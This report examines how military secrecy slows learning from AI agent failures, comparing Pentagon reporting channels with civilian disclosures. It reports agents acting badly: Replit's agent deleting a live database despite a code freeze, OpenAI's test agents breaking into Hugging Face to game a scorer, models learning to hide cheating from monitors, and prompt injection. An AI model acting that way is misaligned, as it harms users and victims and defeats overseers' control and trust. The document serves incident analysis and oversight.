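# Secrecy and learning from the failures of military AI agents

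## AI agents in military use, and how a failure becomes a lesson

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal someone has given it. It may search files, fill in forms, write and run code or place orders, and it may get any of these wrong. When a civilian agent fails, the public often learns of it from users' complaints, reporters' investigations or the vendor's own account. The armed forces handle failures through safety boards, lessons-learned offices and cyber incident reports, often on networks the public cannot see. That secrecy may hide failures that keep recurring, and the armed forces may correct them more slowly than civilian users and developers do.

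The question became practical in 2026. Within a year the US Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, gave more than half of its personnel access to commercial AI models and tools for building agents, and has begun extending both to classified networks. Most of the public evidence is American, so the American system is the main case here.

### Where the US military uses agents

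The largest platform is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for service members, civilian staff and contractors. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, as its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). By September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. (Official counts differ: the headline of Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure from the same week.)

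A senior official said in the spring that staff had also built 100,000 agents on the platform. That number does not separate agents that act on other systems from those that only draft text, and many of the known examples are clerical. A task force that visited Pearl Harbor in July built more than 20 agents for sailors and also automated jobs such as operational reporting and briefing preparation, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026).

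Agent Network is closer to combat. It is one of seven projects in the AI strategy that the department released in January 2026. It started in June under the CDAO, with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk reported that the department calls the agents "human-supervised" and lists predictive targeting among their uses.

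Third, the department announced agreements on May 1, 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight companies already had contracts and others were still settling details. Officials also told Harper's audience at a September conference that frontier models would spread to the secret network, the top secret network and special access programs, the most tightly restricted of all.

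### Six steps from failure to lesson

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its approved limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Either becomes a lesson only when something changes to prevent a repeat, even among people who never heard of the first case. This takes six steps: detecting the event, reporting it, reconstructing what happened, finding the pattern, correcting the problem, and checking the correction.

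Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. *AIR* (2026), a paper on an incident-response system for agents, separately measures how often the system noticed an incident, how often it contained the damage and restored a safe state, and how often it wrote a rule that prevented the same incident in later runs. These measures do not cover whether incidents at different organizations share a cause, which is the part of the problem that secrecy affects most.

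Detecting a failure requires some knowledge of what the right result would have been. Army Cyber Command uses agents on the Army's part of the defense network, and human teams check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents where necessary, as its commander explained in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The right result is harder to determine in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the Maven platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of Operation Epic Fury. They add that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's object identifications in that campaign were correct. In the latest public test figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human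 analysts 84 percent. Outsiders cannot confirm that insiders lack accuracy figures for the campaign, however, because they would not see a classified evaluation.

Reporting a failure takes relatively little information, but someone has to be willing to do it. That person has to recognize that the event is worth reporting, know where to send the report, and write down what the agent did, when, and with what result. If a clerk fixes an agent's mistake without reporting it, the process ends there, whatever network the agent runs on.

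Reconstruction is the most demanding step. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with excessive privileges or a web page with false content.
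- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts. They come last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor give rise to them.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. A log records an agent's instructions, inputs, actions and outputs, and may include the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. The log can show which document the agent read just before it went wrong. The documentation has to identify the model version and the system prompt, because an update can change behavior for every user at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became overly flattering, and even OpenAI could only hypothesize about which changes were responsible. The information about tools has to cover permissions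 as well as actions. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes the user had not intended and left the machine unusable. An investigator who sees only the damage cannot tell whether the agent misread its task or had more access than the task required.

Even a full log may not reveal what a model was doing. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalized models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behavior instead.

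A failure pattern is the same kind of failure recurring across users, units or systems. To find one, someone must have comparable reports from several places. Aviation investigators have a shared scheme for this, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organization's practices. Without common categories, one unit may file "wrong quantity" and another "database error" for the same flaw.

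How a failure is then corrected depends on who controls the faulty part. For example, hidden instructions in a web page might cause an agent to send private data to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The organization using the agent could block the site, but that would protect only that organization, and only from that site. The developer could protect every customer by filtering the agent's inputs better.

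To check that a correction worked, a tester needs to be able to rerun the original failure on the version now in use, and also needs later reports from the field. Kane and Chaudhry note that frontier models change every few months, so one successful test does not stay reliable for long. The Pentagon's independent test office, which might do this work, lost about half its staff in May 2025.

### Five barriers that go by the name of secrecy

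Classified information is information whose disclosure the government has formally judged harmful to national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires that an authorized official be able to identify or describe the damage, and that the information fall into at least one of eight categories. Two of these, "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems, could cover most accounts of an agent failing in an operation. Anyone who reproduces or summarizes classified material must carry its marking into the new document, so a log that quotes a secret plan is itself secret, however trivial the error it records. Classification rarely keeps a failure from being detected, because the agent's users have clearances, but it can stop them from reporting the failure beyond the network, uncleared experts from reconstructing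 it, and anyone from comparing it with civilian cases.

A compartment is a restricted group of people allowed to see certain classified information, which is withheld even from others with clearances. Compartments hinder learning mainly at the fourth step. Two programs may suffer the same failure, each with a complete log and a competent investigator, without anyone having access to both programs.

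Controlled unclassified information is less restricted than classified information. It needs no clearance, but the law limits who may have it and whether officials may release it. GenAI.mil began on a network for this type of information, so reports of many of the department's agent failures are probably controlled rather than classified. These controls can keep the reports from the public and outside researchers. They should obstruct sharing much less inside the department, so if the department did not find patterns in the reports, there would have to be some other explanation.

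Safety privilege keeps certain evidence from safety investigations confidential and prevents its use in discipline and lawsuits. It is meant to make witnesses more willing to talk, so it may help reporting, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing the reconstruction of the failure.

Commercial confidentiality, by contrast, can keep information from the military. A vendor may treat its training methods, system prompts and scaffolding as trade secrets, so an investigator with clearance can have a full log but not see the system factors behind it. Contracts can also hinder correction. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because it never secured the rights. Civilian customers face similar barriers. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues found that these usually lack sensitive material such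 as chains of thought, so the civilian record is an imperfect standard of openness.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

As written in 2009, Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". A president can amend or replace an executive order without Congress. A presidential order of April 1982 on national security information contained the same rule in almost identical words.

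Violations of the ban are hard to prove because it concerns motive, and a report on a failed military agent may both embarrass a command and reveal a real weakness. An official who classifies the report can cite the weakness as the reason. The Obama administration's order allows "authorized holders", people who already have lawful access to the information, to challenge its classification, with an impartial review, protection from retribution and a right of appeal to an interagency panel. This excludes a reporter or a company that runs the same agent in a warehouse. Outsiders can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act or the order's own review provisions, but they must have some idea that the document exists. An agency may still classify a document after receiving the request if the document meets the order's standards and senior officials direct the decision.

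Much overclassification probably involves no wish to conceal anything. In an October 5, 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", as quoted in Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August had described high error rates and frequent overclassification. The 2009 order requires officials to leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt that it needs classification. But an officer who marks a routine failure report secret out of caution has not broken the ban on concealment, and the report is as hard to share as one classified to hide a failure.

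### One wrong supply order, on two networks

Suppose a trucking company and an Army brigade use the same commercial agent to order spare parts. Each needs 40 oil filters. The parts catalogue lists them in boxes of 24, but the software tool the agent uses to read the catalogue leaves out the box size. The agent treats the listing as single filters and orders 40 boxes, so each buyer receives 960 filters.

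The mistake is about equally easy to detect in both places, because someone has to unload the surplus parts. At the company, the parts manager complains to the vendor and attaches the log. The vendor's engineer looks up the model version, reads the catalogue's reply and sees the missing detail. The vendor then searches other customers' complaints and finds similar orders. It changes the tool so that it always returns the package size, reruns the failed orders and watches for new complaints. In a less favorable case, the manager might return the surplus and tell nobody, or the vendor might fix the flaw without publishing anything about it.

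The brigade's agent runs on a secret network, and the order includes a destination and a date for a deployment. The supply sergeant can report the error to cleared colleagues, who can read the log and perhaps notice that the package size is missing. But the tool's code belongs to the vendor, whose engineers may have no way to see the log. As of October 27, 2026, the department was still commissioning a study of, among other things, how vendors could reach customer data on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. So the sergeant adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to confirm package sizes, which works only for that brigade.

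A list of mistaken orders from twenty units would help an analyst spot the flaw, but it would also show which units were stocking up, on what, and when. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that the separate items do not. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a similar case, in which an AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could infer which units would struggle over the next 60 days, though no single document contained that assessment.

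Yet the lesson from the brigade's mistake can be stated without naming a unit, place or date: the catalogue tool omits the package size, and the agent assumes single items. For the lesson to reach the vendor, someone with access to the log must work it out, recognize that it can be shared without revealing the deployment plan, and have the authority to release it.

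## The military channels a failure report would pass through

The armed forces have no reporting channel made for AI failures. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents, though a House subcommittee has proposed one for the Defense Department. For now, a report on a failed agent has to go through channels that the services set up for plane crashes, hacked networks, botched strikes and wasted money. What the failure damaged largely determines which channel the report enters, if any.

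### Mishaps and their classes

The safety channel starts with a mishap, which the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) defines as an unplanned event that injures people, makes them ill or damages property. Staff classify an event as a mishap only if it caused death or one of these harms and no one intended that outcome. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a government reference page for Marines, still listed the 2011 instruction in May 2026.

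The cost of the damage or the severity of the injuries, whichever is worse, determines the class of a mishap:

| Class | Property damage | Injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people hospitalized |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | Nonfatal injury that costs work time beyond the day or shift it happened |
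| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
| E | Under $25,000 | Anything below Class D |

These thresholds have applied since October 1, 2019, according to the Naval Safety Command. The published text of the 2011 instruction still lists lower ones, such as $2 million for Class A. The department requires a safety investigation for Classes A to C and for work-related injuries in Class D. Below that, the services have more discretion.

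The reporting rules are looser for drones than for crewed aircraft. The loss of a drone weighing less than 1,320 pounds is a Class A mishap only if the cost or the injuries reach the Class A threshold. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) also exempts the loss of a drone that a commander knowingly sent into conditions where it might be lost, because the mission was worth the risk. The command then emails the Air Force's chief of safety the date, the location if available, an identifier, a short narrative and the name of whoever accepted the risk, but it does not have to investigate the cause. If an agent had planned a bad route for that drone, a commander could attribute the loss to the accepted risk without anyone examining the route.

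The department-wide rules also exempt sabotage, expected damage in authorized tests, and damage and injuries from direct enemy action, including maneuvers in response to hostile fire. They do not exempt suspected friendly fire. An agent's mistake in combat may therefore not lead to a safety investigation if the enemy did the visible damage.

### Two boards for one crash

After a serious crash, the Air Force usually runs two investigations. A safety investigation board tries to prevent the next crash. An accident investigation board, which works under the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), gathers evidence for every other purpose, including lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure. The Defense Department requires all the services to keep safety and legal investigations apart, and the same people may not conduct both.

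Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes how a safety board works after a Class A mishap. A senior officer leads a group of officers, enlisted airmen and technical experts. The board meets within days of the crash and has about thirty days to finish. It spends the first week to ten days collecting facts and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on findings and recommendations. The command that convened the board can accept the report or send the members back for more work. The board does not face a heavy burden of proof, so it can recommend a repair based on a probable cause.

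Safety investigators cannot force anyone to testify, but they can offer confidentiality to a mechanic who fears that admitting to a skipped step could end a career. Vadnais and King, in *The DoD Safety Privilege*, trace the legal basis for this offer to the 1956 crash of a B-25 bomber. The only survivor, Lieutenant Jack Machin, sued the manufacturer of the propeller assemblies and asked for the safety report. In 1963 a federal court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements and the investigators' deliberations, but not the factual findings of Air Force mechanics who had helped them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Freedom of Information Act did not override this privilege. Vadnais, an Air Force Safety Center attorney, and King, a flight safety officer, argue that witnesses would stop talking without the privilege, though the court rulings do not show that promising confidentiality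 makes people more candid.

An investigator must make the promise explicitly, document it, and offer it only to witnesses who will not cooperate fully without it. It covers what the witness tells the safety investigator. If the witness repeats the same account to the accident board, the safety privilege does not protect that statement. Investigators may make the promise in cases of aviation mishaps, friendly fire, and mishaps with "complex systems" or equipment unique to the military. A service secretary can extend it to other kinds of mishaps.

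An AI agent might well count as a complex system, but that status would matter only after the agent had contributed to a mishap. Air Force rules forbid promises of confidentiality in hazard investigations, which examine dangers spotted before they cause a mishap. An airman who reports that an agent keeps giving mechanics unsafe instructions therefore has less of this protection than a witness who speaks up after an aircraft has crashed.

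Safety privilege, the wider rule, protects testimony as well as the board's findings on causes, its recommendations, the investigators' notes, their reconstructions of the event and their superiors' comments on the report. It does not cover raw facts. For example, the Department of Defense generally allows the release of an animation made only from flight-recorder data, after a check for national security content. An agent's log would probably also count as factual evidence, while the board's explanation of why the agent chose the wrong action would be privileged. The log could still be classified or contain a vendor's trade secrets.

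Officials can still share privileged material for safety purposes, and more widely than its name suggests:

- Each part of the department involved in a mishap receives an unredacted report and may pass it on within the department.
- A contractor can see relevant parts after signing a nondisclosure agreement that explains why it needs them. Only contractors who directly support the investigation may see confidential testimony.
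- The chair and ranking minority member of either armed services committee can personally request a briefing and read the requested portions there. They may not pass the contents to other members, staff or the public.

A safety center can also sanitize a report by removing the date, place, names, equipment numbers, confidential testimony and any other detail that identifies the mishap. The findings and recommendations are then no longer privileged. This does not work if the mishap is so unusual or well publicized that readers would recognize it anyway, which may often be true of the early failures of a new kind of system. Still, safety privilege mainly keeps information from the public, and would not by itself stop a safety center from telling a model's developer what went wrong.

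The public gets the accident board's report instead. It includes all of the factual part of the safety board's report, which the safety board hands over. The accident board does not receive the confidential testimony or the safety board's analysis, so its members have to reach their own view of the cause. There is less to withhold in civil aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses, their statements are not privileged, and the relevant parts go into the public record, according to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet on the different kinds of investigation.

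### What the law makes public

Congress wrote some of these arrangements for aircraft accidents into law in 1992. Section 2254 of Title 10, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, covers accident investigations other than safety investigations. Anyone may ask for unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information before the final report appears. The service secretary must release them if the final report would include them and early release would neither undermine the investigators' work nor compromise national security.

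The final report must state the investigators' opinion of the cause of the accident. If the evidence is too weak to support an opinion, the report must describe any factors they believe caused the accident or contributed substantially to it. Courts may not treat the opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident, which leaves investigators freer to name a cause.

Section 2254 would therefore be useful to outsiders if an agent's route planning contributed to a drone crash and an accident board investigated. The board would have to give an opinion on the cause, and it could hardly do so without discussing the route. But the law covers only aircraft accidents, so it would not require anyone to publish anything if the same agent ruined a supply plan.

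Outsiders see less of what happens before an accident. The military's flight-monitoring programs record ordinary flights so that safety staff can notice risky habits early. The next section of the code, 2254a, lets the Secretary of Defense exempt this data from the Freedom of Information Act. The secretary must find in writing that the data is sensitive and that the public interest in it does not outweigh the need to withhold it. For AI agents, the equivalent data would be logs of tasks that almost went wrong.

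The services also publish mishap statistics. The Naval Safety Command (2026) recorded one Class A submarine mishap in the fiscal year to August 25, compared with none by the same date a year earlier. Such counts can show that accidents are increasing, but not whether software caused the increase.

### Where the services collect lessons

The Department of Defense instruction requires the services to send the lessons from safety investigations promptly to every affected organization in the department, and to exchange mishap data on similar equipment and operations. They must also send their data to a central system within five working days of recording it. If an agent contributed to a serious mishap, these requirements provide the strongest existing channel for passing what one service learned to another.

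However, the categories would make an agent's part in a mishap hard to find. The services file mishaps under aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground or afloat, and use a common scheme for human error. The 2011 instruction has no category for software that misread a command or used the wrong tool, although officials can add categories without rewriting it. An analyst looking for a pattern in agent failures would have to search the written accounts one by one.

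Even basic access to safety and mishap data has been a problem. Federal News Network's *Navy adjusts rollout of enterprise safety reporting system after shutdown delays* (2026) reported that the Navy is replacing several older safety and mishap reporting systems with a single one. A 42-day government shutdown delayed the work, and the Navy rescheduled the main steps for January to May 2026. The Naval Safety Command promised "full visibility and transparency of the data" once the system was fully in place.

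Lessons-learned centers accept reports of events in which nobody was hurt. The Army set up its center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1985, and the other services have similar offices. Their staff collect observations from exercises and operations, look for recurring problems, and circulate handbooks and bulletins, some of which the public can read. The services share a database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), which can be read only with a military account. A user describes what happened and suggests a change, and a lessons manager reviews the entry and can forward it to an office that can act on it. The database has separate versions for unclassified and secret networks, and someone has to remove the secret information from an entry before it can move to the unclassified version.

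JLLIS would be a natural place to report the brigade's 960 oil filters. An entry could state that the catalogue tool leaves out package sizes, and another brigade could find it by searching for the tool's name. But the supply sergeant would have to take the trouble to write the entry. A short written observation also gives an engineer much less information than a log, so the database can help units recognize a problem and work around it but is less suited to finding the cause.

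### The 72-hour rule for contractors

Contractors bound by DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the department's procurement rules, must report certain cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. The clause covers incidents that affect the contractor's systems for handling protected defense information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support. The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, which could help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. The department does not publish the reports.

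The clause can apply even when no one has attacked the agent, because it defines a compromise to include the unintentional disclosure, destruction or loss of information. An agent that posts a password on an outside website, or erases protected files from a contractor's server, could therefore trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. But if an agent only misinterprets the right files, the system and the data are intact, so the company has no cyber incident to report.

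Service members come under different rules. The Joint Staff's 2012 manual on handling cyber incidents had categories for intrusions, malicious code, denial of service, and authorized users whose actions put a system at risk. An agent working through a sergeant's account might fit the last category if, for example, it changed security settings. A plausible but false summary probably wouldn't fit any of them.

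A disputed case from 2026 shows how uncertain the contractor rule can be in practice. WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to a Pentagon environment used by several intelligence agencies. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), which summarized WIRED's investigation, the agent ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the Pentagon's unclassified network to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon would not comment on the state of the systems.

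WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported the event within 72 hours, but nobody has publicly established that the clause applied. The clause covers contractors' systems, so it applies less clearly to a leak from a government-run environment than to one from a company's own server. The public learned of the allegations from reporters and their sources. If anyone filed a report, it has not become public.

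### Civilian harm, operational tests and complaints

The department's civilian-harm instruction of December 2023 directed military commands to assess reports that an operation had killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property, including reports from outsiders such as journalists and aid groups. Assessors asked whether it was more likely than not that a US operation had caused the harm. They can answer that question without reconstructing how an agent reached its recommendation. Congress also requires an annual unclassified report on civilian casualties, which may include a classified annex. The public may therefore learn that a strike killed civilians without learning that an agent had ranked the target.

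Friendly fire gets closer attention, because the Department of Defense requires both a safety investigation and a legal one whenever US or allied forces mistakenly hit their own side. Suppose an agent confuses two vehicles and recommends striking the wrong one, and the crew destroys it. A safety board has to look for causes if American soldiers were inside, but if a family was inside, the case goes mainly to the civilian-harm process. The safety rules are unclear on whether the family's deaths would also count as a mishap, because the crew intended to destroy the vehicle and were wrong only about who was in it.

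Operational test reports come from scheduled tests, so they do not depend on anyone reporting a failure in the field. Testers try out a major system under realistic conditions before the Pentagon buys it in quantity, and its test director reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The director also publishes an annual report, though some results have appeared only in controlled editions that the public cannot read. Testers can repeat a task many times and compare the agent's answers with the correct ones, which few units in the field can do. But a commercial model that reaches staff through a web portal may never go through this kind of test.

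Inspectors general can examine almost any subject. The department's inspector general investigates fraud, waste and abuse, audits programs, and runs a hotline for service members, employees and contractors. Services and commands have their own inspectors general too. The department's office publishes many of its reports, sometimes with redactions, and withholds classified ones. By law, the defense secretary can stop its inquiries into certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans and intelligence, to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. Auditors might well find that dozens of units have the same trouble with an agent. But an audit would start with a complaint or an auditor's choice of topic, and it could take many months.

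### Failures that damage nothing

Suppose an agent deletes a file with a brigade's deployment plan. Nobody is hurt and every computer still works. The Department of Defense instruction defines property damage as damage to "facilities, equipment, property, or materiel", which leaves it unclear whether data counts. If the staff need $80,000 of working hours to rebuild the plan, a safety officer could argue that the deletion is a Class C mishap, since the instruction counts working hours as part of the cost of a repair. A colleague could reply that there was no property to repair. The existing rules do not settle the argument, and it is easier to restore a backup without reporting the deletion.

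A false intelligence summary is further from the definition. If an analyst catches it in time, it is a near miss in the ordinary sense, and it fits the department's definition if acting on it could have led to injury or damage. But under the instruction, staff need only "consider treating" such an event as a near miss, following any guidance from their own service. If nobody catches the error, no one knows there is anything to report, and a commander may act on the summary and get a poor result that looks like bad luck or enemy skill.

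The Department of the Air Force already requires its people to report certain deficiencies in nuclear weapon systems and procedures, under the code name Dull Sword, even if nobody was hurt and nothing broke. A similar rule for agents could specify which failures to report, such as using a tool without permission or inventing a source. However, the Air Force's safety database does not take classified reports, which staff send by secure email instead, so someone who searches only the database for a pattern will miss them. Reports about agents on secret networks would have the same problem.

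Air Force personnel must also report hazards, under the categories of aviation, ground, space or weapons. An agent that tells mechanics to skip an inspection is an aviation hazard, but one that reports a troop movement that never happened has no obvious category.

Safety studies are more flexible and can combine two or more similar events. One of the Air Force's examples is a set of radar outages at different sites that nobody would otherwise have to report. A study of agents that keep deleting files would work the same way. But these studies are voluntary, and nobody can propose one without knowing about at least two cases.

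### Three invented failures

The table below applies the channels to three invented cases. In the first, an agent's intelligence summary describes a working radar site as abandoned, and an analyst notices the error before anyone acts on the summary. In the second, a contractor's agent sends a password from the company's own server, which holds protected defense information, to an outside website. In the third, a 900-pound drone on an exercise follows an agent's faulty route into an empty shed on the base. Nobody is hurt, but the drone and the shed together cost $1.2 million.

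| Channel | False report | Leaked credential | Misdirected drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | No, because there was no injury or damage | No | Yes, as a Class B mishap |
| Accident board or other legal investigation | Not under the mishap rules | Not under the mishap rules | Yes, because an aircraft was lost |
| Lessons-learned center | If someone submits it | If someone submits it | Likely, through the safety investigation or a separate entry |
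| Cyber incident report | No, unless someone tampered with the agent or its data | Yes, within 72 hours if the clause is in the contract | No, unless an intrusion caused the error |
| Civilian-harm assessment | No | No | No, but possible if it had hit a home during an operation |
| Operational test report | Only if testers met the same fault | Only if testers met the same fault | Only if testers met the same fault |
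| Inspector general | After a complaint, or if an auditor chooses the subject | After a complaint, or if an auditor chooses the subject | After a complaint, or if an auditor chooses the subject |
| Likely public record | None | None, unless someone tells a reporter | A legal investigation report, without any classified parts |

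## How civilian agent failures become public, and what stays hidden

Civilian agents have no mishap classes or safety boards. Some of their failures go unreported because an employee just corrects the mistake, as also happens in the armed forces. Others become public through users' posts, victims' notices, press reports and vendors' postmortems, which are written accounts of what failed, why, and what the vendor changed. Outside researchers and new reporting laws have begun to add to these sources. Military secrecy has to be judged against the public record they produce together.

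### A user's complaint

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. He posted about the deletion on X on July 18. In his screenshots, the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" (SFist, 2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20, according to LatestLY. He offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a draft could not touch a customer's real data. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and was adding a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to the code.

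Civilian disclosure rarely works better than it did in the Replit case. Lemkin had the evidence and was free to publish it, and Replit had a commercial reason to quickly make changes that would also protect other customers. Those changes limited the damage a disobedient agent could do, but they did not explain why this one had disobeyed, and Lemkin's screenshots could not either.

### The Hugging Face breach

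In the best-documented civilian case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion that week and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had closed the flaw that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and informed law enforcement. It had also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

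Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and reconstructed the sequence in hours with the help of AI models. But it did not know whose agents had carried out the intrusion or which model they ran on. A victim's records can show what an agent did on the victim's own machines, but very little about the agent's instructions or training.

OpenAI had that information but did not know it was relevant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI notified Hugging Face that same day, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Willison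 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk by OpenAI staff to describe how the discovery came when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21. Its own alert might have led it to discover its role without notice from Hugging Face. But by July 21 Hugging Face had disclosed the breach and the police were involved, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

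The public account then changed several times. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that the agents had been trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. A week later it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized less flattering facts from the technical report of August 26. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call had let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission and one of them use an improvised message board.

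Two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* noted that they found roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. They also corrected the earlier explanation of the motive. Forlini reported that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not properly earned. A developer who believed the first explanation might have tried to prevent another attack mainly by hiding the answers better.

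OpenAI limited what the outside investigators could study and publish, however. It asked them to study only July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and June. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, but it could redact any non-public information from what they published. According to METR (2026), the two sides agreed on wording to describe the redactions, and a statement at the top of the analysis tells readers whether the investigators thought anything important was missing. OpenAI's own report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents.

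Weeks before the analysis appeared, METR had called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. No company currently has to grant any of this access. State prosecutors have more power. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked it to preserve internal documents, but prosecutors may never publish what they obtain.

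OpenAI's corrections go well beyond the original flaw. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already understood the case.

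### Disclosures that took months

Axios noted that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its models had entered the systems of three organizations since April. In late August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's exposure may have led other developers to search their records or to publish what they already knew, but the dates alone do not show which.

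Google's case, which dated from May 2026, became public through press reports, and the company confirmed it that September. In Australia, an AI agent gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the responsible company did not tell the government until September 10. For those twelve weeks, officials had no warning that they should check what the agent had seen.

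| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025, by the 18th | By July 18, by the user | The victim found it himself | July 18 by the user; July 20 by the company |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Same week by the victim; July 20 by OpenAI | July 20 | July 16 by the victim; July 21 by OpenAI; August 26 by outside investigators |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 |
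| Google | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | September, after press reports |
| Australian Medicare | June 18, 2026 | By September 10 | September 10 | After the notice to the government |

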